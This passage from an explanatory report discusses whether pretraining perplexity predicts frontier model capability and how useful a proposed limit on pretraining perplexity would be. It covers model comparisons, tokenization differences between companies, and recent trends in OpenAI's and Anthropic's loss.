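| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost equal loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

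This is the most direct evidence from frontier models against the idea that pretraining fixes capability, if capability means what a finished model can do. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The o-series models write long chains of thought before they answer, so part of their lead comes from that extra computation. OpenAI also measured the loss on code from its own projects, and two models can predict that code equally well but differ in mathematical ability. Pretraining clearly matters too, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points in the same table.

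Ivanov's estimate for models with public weights, introduced in the opening section, was meant to separate the two influences. Ivanov fitted each model's score on Epoch AI's index to its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, which gives the estimate of 52% (95% interval 35 to 75%). The release date stands in for everything that improved apart from perplexity, including longer reasoning, so the estimate isn't the share due to post-training alone. It also concerns only the rate of improvement, so pretraining could account for half of the recent improvement and still be necessary for everything a model does.

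In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's base models barely improved in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz therefore attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

Perplexity is harder to compare between companies because it is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both need 20 bits to encode a sentence. A model that divides the sentence into 12 tokens has a perplexity of 2^(20/12), or about 3.2, while one that divides it into 20 tokens has a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit because they use many more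 tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the bits by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes this problem, but the companies also use different test data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, therefore reports that only the shapes of the two published curves can be compared.

A company could also raise its model's perplexity without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so obvious but might miss subtler versions. They also find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to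 produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits because it would slow development somewhat. Pachocki had listed progress outside pretraining as one of the proposal's difficulties, so the two sides disagree more about how much a partial limit is worth than about the facts.

The balance between the stages may also be shifting back toward pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as confirming that pretraining is still improving. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining for two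 years and then applied two years of research at once. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 combined a large fall in loss with a marked rise in capability over the company's best public model.

The perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen faster than its earlier trend, but two capability indices have not departed from theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR suggests that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If METR is right, a base model's skill at predicting the next token and a finished model's skill at using thousands of tokens to solve a problem can improve at different rates.
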